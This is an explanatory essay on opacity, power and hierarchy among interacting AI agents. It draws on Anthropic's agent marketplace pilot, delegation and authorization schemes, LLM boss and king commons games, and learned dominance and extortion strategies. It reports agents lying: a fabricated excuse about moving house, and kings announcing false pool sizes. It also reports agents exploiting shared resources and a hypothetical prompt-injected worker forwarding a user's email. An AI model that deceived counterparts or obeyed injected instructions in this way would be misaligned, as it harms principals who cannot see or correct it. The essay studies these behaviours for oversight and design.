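# Power, Hierarchy and Harm in Opaque Interactions Between AI Agents

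## What opaque interaction between machines is

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies and individuals use agents to buy and sell, book appointments and write software, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents. An interaction between agents is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot follow its content, causes or effects. Opacity matters most where one agent has some power over another, since the person who loses out may never know.

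*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small case, a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without going back to their humans for approval. One employee, Celine, had a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair. Another, Rowan, wanted a bike of any kind. Celine's agent asked for $75, Rowan's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run of the same market, the same seller sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Celine's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time, in the $65 sale and on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, in the $38 sale.

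Celine and Rowan could see part of this. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and let employees read the haggling in two of them on Slack. The employees could not step in, and Anthropic did not tell them until the end which run would count or that the models differed. The researchers who built the market could see far more, including each agent's instructions and the model behind it. But even they could find the stronger model's advantage only by comparing sales across runs. Among 44 items that sold in two runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku, the Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. An outsider would have seen a used bike sell at a believable price. Employees' fairness ratings for individual deals were almost identical for the two models, in the middle of the scale. This was a pilot with volunteers from one firm and little money at stake, but it had most of the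 features that make the subject difficult.

### Agents, principals and the links between them

Celine and Rowan are principals, the people or organisations that an agent acts for. Their agents ran on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and can also plan, use tools and converse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. Agents today usually contain an LLM but don't have to, since chess engines and self-driving cars run loops too.

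The same study defines a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents because each has its own context. Agents may be linked by a chat message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write, so they can interact without addressing each other.

Within one organisation, agents are usually linked by an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and hands them to worker agents. Commercial coding agents already work this way. Agents with different principals may also interact on a shared platform, as in Anthropic's market, or through a calendar or codebase that both can edit.

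Agents with no prior connection need a common format to communicate, and two protocols now supply one. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 for delegating work between agents. An agent publishes a "card", a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, receives an identifying number for it and tracks it through states such as working, completed or rejected. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. An agent may well use both, accepting a task over A2A and calling its tools over MCP.

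The amount of traffic over these links is harder to judge. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says more than 150 organisations support A2A. It lists live uses, including Huawei's phone assistant, which hands long tasks to agents inside apps, and shopping agents that deal with merchants' agents over products and prices. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. But the Agentic AI Foundation hosts the protocol it is promoting, and neither endorsements nor downloads measure use. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another and that many of the existing links were simple one-way hand-offs, so the infrastructure seems to be somewhat ahead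 of the traffic.

### Four layers of opacity

The innermost layer is the model itself. Earlier agents often followed rules that engineers had written down. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call such a system a "Glass Box". If it advises someone to take an umbrella, an engineer can trace the advice to a stored fact about rain and a stored rule about umbrellas. An LLM has no such list of facts and rules. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, and it generates text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, had already argued that systems like this are hard to interpret even for the scientists who create them, and that reading the source code may do little to predict their behaviour, though they acknowledged some progress in interpretability research. Trade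 secrecy makes interpretation harder still, since outsiders can often observe only a commercial system's inputs and outputs. Even with full access to Opus, Celine would not have had a ready explanation of why her agent answered $55 with $65.

The messages between agents can also be opaque. A principal may have no access to them, and agents can bypass words by passing each other internal numerical states, a practice known as latent communication. Even messages in plain English can be ambiguous or false. Bădică and colleagues point out that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal languages for agents sought to reduce. In Anthropic's market, one agent falsely excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. A reader who took that message at face value would have misunderstood the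 exchange, even though the message itself was easy to read.

The other party's identity and configuration form another layer of opacity. Under A2A, as Ghumare explains, an agent learns only what the card and the task states reveal about its counterpart's tools, memory, model or internal plan. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides an agent's identity into the trained model, the configured agent with its standing instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated to the agent. These can change separately. For example, an attacker who inserts new instructions into an agent changes its conduct without changing the model. Rowan could easily have learned whose agent was selling the bike, but he had no way to learn which model it ran on.

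Finally, some patterns are collective, and no single log contains them. The $3.64 gap is one example. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, includes a larger one from financial markets. High-frequency trading programs tend to react alike to the same public information, so their trades move together. They amplified the price swings in the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, though they did not cause it. Each program's own log might show only a sensible response to the market. Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures have no single point of fault to blame, because the behaviour exists only in the system as a whole.

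Seeing into one of these layers does not reveal the others. Suppose Celine has every message from the $38 sale but does not know which model wrote them. If someone tells her, one low price still looks like ordinary haggling. With the prices from all four runs and the models' names, she could detect the gap, but not what inside the models produced it. Even a complete theory of how her agent works, if anyone had one, would not be enough to derive the price, which also depended on what Rowan's agent wrote and on who else wanted a bike.

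The layers are connected, however. Anthropic could calculate the price gap only because it knew which model had acted for whom. An inspector who saw every price but not the model names could not have attributed the gap to the models.

### Transparency, understandability and verifiability

Calls for more openness about AI often conflate several demands, even though meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. Transparency means that someone discloses information about agents and their interactions to a stated audience. Understandability means that a person can correctly work out what happened and why from the available information. Verifiability means that a person can check a claim about an agent or an interaction without trusting whoever makes it.

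A shopper might use an agent that buys regularly from a merchant's agent. The merchant publishes a model card, a document on the training data, intended uses and test results of the model behind its agent. Publishing the card is transparency, but the card doesn't explain why the shopper paid the price she did. She also can't check the card, because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, it carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

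The merchant could instead publish nothing and have its server present a cryptographic credential to the shopper's agent. The agent can then confirm that it is communicating with a recognised process. This provides verifiability with hardly any disclosure and no insight, because the credential authenticates the running software but doesn't show what it will do next.

In another case, the merchant offers neither card nor credential. After months of purchases, the shopper correctly works out that the merchant's agent lowers its price after a second refusal. She understands the interaction well enough to profit from it, but nobody disclosed the rule to her, and she could not prove it to anyone else.

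### Machines as social actors

Some researchers study machines as the shopper did, by watching what they do over many encounters. Rahwan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that scientists study intelligent machines much as biologists study animals, by observation and experiment in the surroundings where the behaviour occurs. They argued that AI agents were mostly studied by the people who had built them, and that builders mainly test whether a system performs its intended task. They borrowed four questions about behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. They asked these questions about single machines, groups of machines, and groups that mix machines with people. They observed that some individual behaviour makes little sense until one looks at the group. A textbook, *Agentic Large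 Language Models* (2026), extends the programme to LLM agents, partly because the workings of large networks are so hard to trace analytically.

Tsvetkova and colleagues went further and called for a "new sociology of humans and machines", which would treat both as members of one social system. Their central claim is that collective outcomes in such systems cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the humans or of the machines alone. The abstract states this without qualification, but the body of the article says more carefully that the outcomes cannot "necessarily" be deduced from individual preferences and behaviour.

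Their evidence supports the careful version, that collective results cannot be derived from the agents alone but can sometimes be derived from the agents and how they are connected. Several of the studies they review are computer simulations that derive collective results from the agents' rules and the network that joins them. For instance, whether a few persistently cooperative bots raise cooperation among people depends partly on where the bots are in the network. This is still a problem for oversight, because a company that inspects each of its agents separately may approve every one of them and miss what they do together. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) has since brought the two programmes together, emphasising how people and machines influence each other over time.

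Near the end of their article, Tsvetkova and colleagues raise two questions for ethicists but don't answer them. They ask whether all machines should be equal, and whether we should "allow status hierarchies", which might reflect and worsen existing inequalities among people.

### Power and hierarchy

An answer requires a way to tell when one agent ranks above another. Power here means an agent's ability to affect what others do or receive, and it has three measures.

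One measure of an agent's power is what it can force on other agents. An orchestrator decides which workers exist and what they are allowed to access. Under A2A, an agent that has delegated a task can ask to cancel it before it finishes, and the agent that receives a task can reject it. Another measure is the share an agent obtains, as when a seller gets $65 for a bike that might have fetched $38. The third is how far others follow it. According to a study in Tsvetkova and colleagues' review, traders in one online cryptocurrency market followed a bot's purchases with their own, and buying volumes rose.

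An agent may score high on one measure and low on another. Celine's Opus agent got a good share although it could not force Rowan's agent to buy anything. Traders copied the bot in the cryptocurrency market even though it had no rights over them.

Differences in power form a hierarchy when they settle into a ranking. In an assigned hierarchy, designers set the ranking through roles, rights or the order in which agents act. An emergent hierarchy is a stable ranking that arises from the agents' interactions without anyone programming it. Anthropic's market does not clearly show either one. Opus agents did better on average, but the company handed out the models at random and gave neither model authority over the other. A week of trading is also too short to show that a ranking would last.

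Interacting machines do not always form a hierarchy. Wikipedia's bots fix errors, add links and undo vandalism. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that interactions between these bots were more reciprocal and balanced than those between human editors, and showed no status effects. But most of the bots followed simple text-matching rules and had little to gain from one another, so they are weak evidence about agents that bargain, learn from past encounters and decide whom to believe.

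## Power that designers assign to some agents

The simplest hierarchies among agents are those that designers assign, such as ranking an orchestrator above its workers. Designers can also give an agent authority by letting it act after the others have committed themselves, showing it information the others cannot see, or allowing it to penalise other agents or block their actions. Human organisations often stop any one person from both initiating and approving an important action, and Reid and colleagues suggest applying the same rule to agents. An agent that proposed a payment would then need another agent or a person to approve it.

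### How authority passes down a chain

Suppose a traveller gives her agent a budget of $900 and access to her email and calendar, and asks it to arrange a trip. The agent acts as an orchestrator. It gives the hotel to one worker and the flights to another, and the hotel worker calls a booking tool. *Bounded Agents* (2026) models such an arrangement as a chain from the user through the orchestrator and the worker to the tool. At each link, the new agent's scope (what it is allowed to do) is an overlap:

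new agent's scope = scope of the agent above it ∩ scope that the new role needs

The hotel worker gets travel dates and a payment because its role calls for them, but it does not get the email. The surrounding software computes the overlap, so a mistaken or manipulated agent cannot widen it. The software also tracks six limits that can only fall along the chain, including those on further delegations, irreversible effects and computing cost.

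Without this narrowing, the orchestrator might pass on its own credential, and the hotel worker could then read all of the traveller's email. If a hotel's web page contained hidden instructions to forward her messages, and the worker followed them, the mail service would accept the request because the credential was valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this misuse to overly broad authority, context lost between steps, and components further down the chain that act for a purpose nobody approved. For similar reasons, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the last service in the chain must check every link back to the user, not only the agent making the request.

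*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a theorem that delegation cannot amplify authority if every step narrows the scope and a checkpoint verifies the narrowing. Each agent's rights are then a subset of the rights of whoever delegated to it, so the last agent's rights are a subset of the user's. The assumptions can be hard to meet. The credential has to spell out what it permits in terms the checkpoint can evaluate, and a label such as "travel" is too vague. Shared limits also have to be tracked jointly. If an orchestrator with a $900 limit gives each of two workers a $600 limit, each worker's limit is lower than the orchestrator's, but together they can spend $1,200.

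The checks seem to be fast enough. The same paper cites a technical report on cA2A, which adds such checks to the Agent2Agent protocol. Across 5,400 generated chains, the report puts verification at about 0.22 milliseconds per link. Choosing the right scope in the first place looks harder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that selects the scope automatically and uses cryptography to stop later agents from widening it. The paper notes that the selection may depend on a model, and the cryptography cannot correct a scope that was too broad from the start.

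It isn't always clear which of two permissions is narrower. Permission to read one email is narrower than permission to read the whole inbox, but permission to read the whole inbox is hard to compare with permission to send one message from it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) leaves such rankings to each field of application, and notes that it is easier to limit which resources an agent can reach than to limit everything it might do.

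Even a perfect chain of this kind mainly restrains the agents lower down. The agent at the top has the most authority and may use all of it without breaking a rule.

### Bosses and kings in SovSim

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what LLM agents do with such authority. In the simulation, SovSim, four agents share a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round an agent withdraws a multiple of $3, normally up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a cap of $120, but if less than $12 remains the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round, in points, is:

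payoff = (own withdrawal ÷ 3) + (pool left after all withdrawals ÷ 4)

An agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it withdraws, while each dollar left in the pool earns all four agents a quarter of a point each. Withdrawing a dollar therefore earns the agent slightly more in that round but reduces the group's total from one point to a third of a point.

Borah ran four versions of the game. In the citizen game, all four agents choose at once, under the same rules. In the boss game, three workers choose first, and the boss then sees what each of them took and chooses last, with the same $30 limit. In the third version, a king also chooses last, after three peasants, but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, a misreporting king can do the same and is the only one who can see the size of the pool. This king announces a size before the peasants choose, and they know that the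 announcement may be false.

All four agents in a run used the same model. The main experiment covered six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta. Borah then added DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3, Grok-4.1, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash. Each model played each game five times. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Borah measured the fall in each model's survival rate against its own rate in the citizen game, then averaged the results.

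| Game | What the fourth agent can do | Runs that survived, six main models | Average fall in survival rate, six main models | Average fall, all eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Same as the others | 27 of 30 | | |
| Boss | Acts last and sees the others' withdrawals | 14 of 30 | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| King | Also takes any amount | 7 of 30 | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| Misreporting king | Also announces the size of the pool | 4 of 30 | 86.7% | 87.3% |

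The result for bosses depends heavily on the choice of models, since four of the five added models kept the pool alive in every boss run. The result for kings varies less between models, though GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash were exceptions and survived every run of the ordinary king game.

Borah reran the king game on two models with neutral names in place of words like "king" and "peasant", and little changed. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still survived in all five. This suggests that the original results did not come from the words leading the models to act out stories about tyrants.

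### Greed or poor foresight

If each of the four agents withdraws $15 from a full pool of $120, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. Each agent earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 points per round, or 240 over twelve rounds. If the three peasants still withdraw $15 each but the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, the king earns 75/3 = 25 points, each peasant earns 5, and the pool is empty. The king earns 5 more points that round than it would have by withdrawing $15, but loses the 220 points it could have earned over the next eleven.

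If the peasants kept to $15, a king that planned ahead and cared only about its own score would match them for eleven rounds and take the $75 in the twelfth, for a total of 245. Taking the $75 early suggests that the king has not looked ahead, or that it expects the pool to collapse anyway.

GPT-4o's kings behaved much like the patient version. They withdrew modest amounts through round eleven, then about $75 in round twelve, explaining that they didn't need to consider sustainability in the final month. Human annotators labelled 90% of their sampled reasoning as prosocial, meaning concerned with the group's welfare, but patient self-interest would have produced much the same restraint.

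GPT-4o-mini did nearly the opposite. In one run its peasants left $78 and its king took $72, having correctly calculated that this would earn 25.5 points that round. The king also wrote that it was leaving a reasonable amount for the pool to regenerate, although the remaining $6 was below the $12 threshold. Agents running on the same model averaged about 258 points in the citizen game, so the king's power left even the king far worse off. As king, the model failed to apply what it could work out when asked directly. In separate tests it identified a sustainable withdrawal every time, and all six main models preferred the patient strategy to the immediate one in at least 92% of questions.

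In other runs the peasants did much of the damage. Those running on o3 and o4-mini often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each of them should withdraw the full $30. That argument is weaker with eleven rounds to go than in a single round, where it is a good one, because the king also has something to lose. Still, the king's right to take everything could lead the peasants to ruin the pool before the king used that right. Peasants running on Llama-3.3-70B tried to cooperate but adjusted too little. After a king's $60 withdrawal cut the next round's pool to $30, they took $9 each, which left only $3.

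The clearest case of greed with foresight is GPT-5's boss, which took about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9 each until the last round. Total withdrawals stayed just under $60, so the pool recovered each time and survived in all five runs. At those rates, the boss earned 25.75 points a round and each worker earned 18.75. Measured by survival rate, this is a complete success. Many of Borah's collapses therefore look like failures of planning and trust, and some of the exploitation occurred in runs where the pool survived.

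Misreporting kings in the six main models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one below the true value, which encourages peasants to take less. Their prompt included a statement that the announcement need not be true, so the count shows how readily they lied when given the option, not whether they would have thought of lying on their own. Compared with the ordinary king game, false announcements did not detectably shorten the life of the pool, but they did increase the king's share.

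### Human bosses and kings

Borah adapted these games from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with students at two American universities. The pool and the payoff rule were the same, but each group of four played only once. Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals, but groups with a boss did not. With only eight boss groups and nine groups of equals, however, a moderate effect of having a boss would have been easy to miss.

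The human game has only one round, so a king who takes everything gives up no later earnings. The game therefore tests greed but not foresight. Peasants left an average of $13.41 of the $30 that each could have withdrawn, so the pool held about $70 when the king moved. The kings then took about $48, leaving roughly $22 that they could have taken at a small profit.

Borah compares these people with LLM kings in their first round and finds GPT-4o the closest, at $17.40 against a human average of $18.16. But Cox and colleagues plotted choices relative to $30, so the $18.16 appears to be what kings took beyond their first $30. If so, GPT-4o took little more than a third of what people took. GPT-4o's last round is a fairer comparison because, like the people, it had no later rounds to consider. It withdrew about $75 in that round, well above the human average.

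The students also treated a common pool differently from other people's contributions. In a game with equivalent payoffs, players began with private money and could pay some of it into a group fund, and the king could then take from the fund. The peasants were about as generous as in the pool game, but kings took only $0.63 on average. Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, report the same contrast, with unequal power lowering efficiency more when people take from a pool than when they contribute to one. Borah left out the contribution games, so SovSim does not show whether LLM kings would take less from what others had contributed.

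SovSim has other limits. Each society used only one model, so the study cannot show what happens when a strong model rules weaker ones. The agents could not talk, form coalitions or punish anyone, which are among the ways that real communities protect a shared resource. Punishment might not have been enough, since in an earlier simulation that Borah reviews, reasoning models tended to opt out of costly punishment and live off others' contributions. The five runs are also less informative than five independent runs would be, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time and some produced identical results in all five. Newer models have superseded those in the study, and better planners might avoid many of the collapses while still taking the larger share that GPT-5's boss took.

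### When a leader helps

Other evidence suggests that a leader can save a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight agents harvest from a shared stock for up to six cycles. The stock regrew by a random factor after each cycle. Four agents in each group were candidates for leader, and their prompts gave them characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a harvesting policy, the other agents voted, and the winner's policy guided the next harvest. Only the winner saw how much each agent had actually taken, and it reported to the group before an open discussion.

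These leaders had more information than the other agents and the right to set the agenda, but no special claim on the stock. All agents harvested at the same time, and a leader could lose the next election. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups, and their stock lasted 128.6% longer. These figures cover GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and include some larger groups of twenty.

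The leader's character seems to matter more than whether the leader is elected. In eight-agent GPT-4o groups instructed to be honest, the average total harvest was 179 units with elected leaders and 118 with no leader. It was 221 under a permanent prosocial leader and 101 under a permanent competitive one, where the stock usually collapsed in the first cycle. Voters seldom chose competitive candidates, so the main benefit of elections may be to protect groups from a bad leader when nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance. Harvests were less equal in elected groups than under the permanent prosocial leader (0.79 against 0.97, where 1 means equal harvests), partly because competitive candidates still took large harvests for themselves.

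However, the elected groups differed from the leaderless groups in membership as well as leadership. Leaderless groups contained only neutral voters, while elected groups also included candidates prompted to value the group's harvest. Some of the improvement may come from these candidates' small harvests rather than from leadership itself.

Leaders may not always need to be generous. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a Mars colony in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they pushed others harder to contribute. That approach may work less well with a shared stock, where members need to limit what they take.

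Faulkner's leaders and Borah's kings differ in too many ways to compare directly; for example, Faulkner's agents could also talk. Borah's games isolate one of the differences. A boss and a king both move last with full information, but only the boss has a $30 limit. Across the six main models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. For GPT-5, the figures were 12 and 3.8. A designer can therefore reduce the damage without changing the model by capping what the leader can take while still letting it coordinate the others.

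The power to vote a leader out is a less certain safeguard, because it depends on what the voters know. In Faulkner's groups, the leader gave the first account of each harvest and had an interest in how it looked. When the prompts allowed deception, the average total harvest fell from 171 to 122 in GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates, while groups with more generous candidates did about as well as before.

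## Pecking orders that learning agents form by themselves

Agents that start with the same rules and rights can still form a hierarchy. The clearest demonstrations use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards.

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) showed that small groups of reinforcement learning agents can settle into a pecking order. Unlike the kings in SovSim, the agents at the top had no extra rights. The agents played Chicken, a standard model of conflict in which two players each choose "hawk" (stand firm) or "dove" (yield). Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor face a similar choice. If one player yields, the hawk gets 5 points and the dove gets −2. If both yield, each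 gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10.

### What a ranking saves, and who pays for it

Suppose the two robots know nothing about each other and both play hawk with probability p. Against such an opponent, a robot can expect:

payoff from dove = 0 × (1 − p) − 2p = −2p

payoff from hawk = 5 × (1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

If one action scored higher on average, both robots would shift toward it, so their behaviour is stable only when the two actions score the same. That happens at p = 5/13, or about 38%. Each robot then averages −10/13, or about −0.77, points per meeting. They collide in only 15% of meetings, but they lose about twice as many points in those collisions as they gain overall in the other meetings.

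If one robot always plays hawk and the other always yields, they never collide and they average 1.5 points. Neither can do better by changing alone, since the subordinate would get −10 instead of −2 if it played hawk too. But the subordinate could expect −0.77 with no ranking, so the ranking reduces conflict at the subordinate's expense.

In a larger group, most members gain from a pecking order. If six agents form a single ranking and meet at random, the top agent averages 5 points per meeting and each agent below averages 1.4 points less than the one above it, which gives 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The group's average rises from −0.77 to 1.5, and only the bottom agent does worse than −0.77. An overseer who looked only at the group's average would miss that agent's loss.

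### Three hundred groups of six

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only a number that identified its current opponent. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played one round. After every 512 episodes, they updated their networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They earned points only from the games, not for rank.

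The researchers defined an agent's aggressiveness toward an opponent as the share of their meetings in which it played hawk. They called one agent dominant over another if its aggressiveness was higher by more than 0.55. An agent that plays hawk 90% of the time against one that does so 10% of the time is therefore dominant, but 70% against 30% is not enough.

The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose a winner for each pair. Only 6! = 720 of them, about 2.2%, have no cycles. If each pair had settled its ranking independently, nearly all the hierarchies would have had cycles.

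Chance seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. Drawing 300 times at random from the 720 cycle-free orders would give about 245 different ones on average, close to the number that Rachum and colleagues found. Their agents all had the same design, so a high rank was not a sign of merit. In some other simulations, rank follows ability. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026), for example, uses rules under which agents inherit different abilities and abler agents lead more often.

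The experiment does not establish why cycles were so rare, but one plausible reason is that each agent used a single network against all its opponents. An agent that learned to play hawk against one opponent may therefore have become slightly more aggressive toward the others. Biologists observe something similar in animals and call it the winner effect.

A second experiment fits this explanation. The researchers took two agents from an established group and added four untrained ones, which took over the numbers of the missing members. After training, the newcomers' rankings among themselves matched those of their predecessors with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. The two experienced agents took no part in the contests between newcomers, but they played hawk against some newcomers and dove against others, as they had with the previous holders of those numbers.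 The newcomers seem to have applied what they learned from this to one another. In a group like this, replacing an agent may not reset its rank, because the remaining agents treat the replacement as they treated its predecessor.

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice. They chose the learning rate that made the match with mice closest, so the resemblance is weak evidence. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, so the stability of the hierarchy depends on how fast the agents learn.

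### Recognition and memory

The researchers tested whether the agents needed to recognise one another by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in a share of meetings that ranged from none to all. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the smaller the gaps in aggressiveness became.

A full linear hierarchy is impossible unless agents can recognize one another. Agents in the middle must play hawk against those below them and dove against those above, but an agent that cannot tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike. Without recognition, a group of two permanent hawks and four permanent doves would still be stable with these payoffs, though the hawks would keep colliding with each other and the doves would have no order among themselves. Recognition only requires each agent to have a lasting name or number, and does not depend on knowing which model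 an agent runs on.

Agents that recognise each other need not form a ranking. Two agents could take turns playing hawk, which would also average 1.5 points but without a permanent loser. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) discusses a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players want to avoid choosing the same option but both prefer the one with the higher payoff. Turn-taking is the outcome that is both efficient and fair, and in an earlier experiment some pairs of people learned to alternate almost perfectly. People took turns more often when they could see each other's approach before committing.

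Rachum's agents could not take turns yielding, because they saw who their opponent was but not who had yielded last time. The experiment shows that learning agents can form a ranking when they cannot take turns, but it does not show what they would do if they could do either.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

In Chicken, the dominant agent gains because the other would lose even more by standing firm. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) identifies a subtler form of power in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players, X and Y, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting always scores more than cooperating, although both players do better if both cooperate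 than if both defect.

Let s_X and s_Y be the players' average scores over many rounds, and P the 1 point that each gets when both defect. Press and Dyson showed that X can enforce this relation on its own:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, whatever Y gains above 1 point, X gains three times as much. X needs to remember only the last round and can follow a simple rule:

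| Last round | X got | Y got | (X's points − 1) − 3 × (Y's points − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is X's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of the entry in the fourth column. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof of why such a rule works. X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so over many rounds the adjustments, and therefore the fourth column, must average zero. This means that s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). The proof makes no assumption about how Y plays.

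If Y always defects, X eventually stops cooperating and both get 1 point per round. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in 4. Y then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 1.91 points per round, and X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73. Y cannot average more than 1.91 against this rule, so a Y that adapts to raise its own score ends up always cooperating. Two players who always cooperated would get 3 each. Y's principal, looking only at Y's scores, might see that they had nearly doubled from 1 point.

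Press and Dyson simulated partners that adapted in small steps to improve their own scores against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every adapting partner would do so. There is also a limit to how much the extortioner can demand, because the partner's best score falls toward 1 as the extortion factor rises, and its reason to cooperate disappears.

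A longer memory doesn't help the partner. A partner that understands what is happening can defect and hold both players near 1 point until X offers better terms, but this works only if X is paying attention and able to change. If X has fixed its rule and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, defecting won't win the partner better terms. An agent too crude to adapt may therefore extract more than a sophisticated one.

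### When extortion fails

When two extortioners meet, neither benefits from extortion. Each one's rule requires its own gain above 1 point to be a multiple, greater than one, of the other's. Only gains of zero satisfy both rules, so each player gets 1 point. This matters in a population where successful strategies spread, because an extortioner that does well will soon face more extortioners.

A strategy can beat a rival in every match and still die out. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives the example of a related rule that holds its opponent's score at 2. It scores 2.45 against "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. But win-stay players earn 3 with each other, while players using the rule earn 2 among themselves, so the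 win-stay players take over. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that more forgiving relatives of these strategies do well in all but the smallest populations.

Hilbe and colleagues identified two settings where extortion can last. The first is a very small population, of about ten or fewer individuals with the payoffs they used, where doing better than one's rivals matters more than earning a high payoff. The second is an interaction between two separate populations, where extortioners do not have to face each other. The population that adapts more slowly has the advantage. In their simulation of host animals and the microbes living in them, the slower-adapting hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Merchants' agents and shoppers' agents could also be separate populations, and if one side's agents adapted much faster than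 the other's, the slower side might take most of the surplus.

Recognition can also help extortioners. Adami and Hintze show that coercive strategies can survive if the agents using them recognize each other by a tag and cooperate, at least until their victims learn to copy the tag or develop one of their own.

Computer programs can also extort people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against programs. When play went on long enough and people knew that their opponent was a machine, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

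### Shaping what another agent learns

Press and Dyson worked out their rule by hand, but agents can also learn to exploit a partner's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open LLM.

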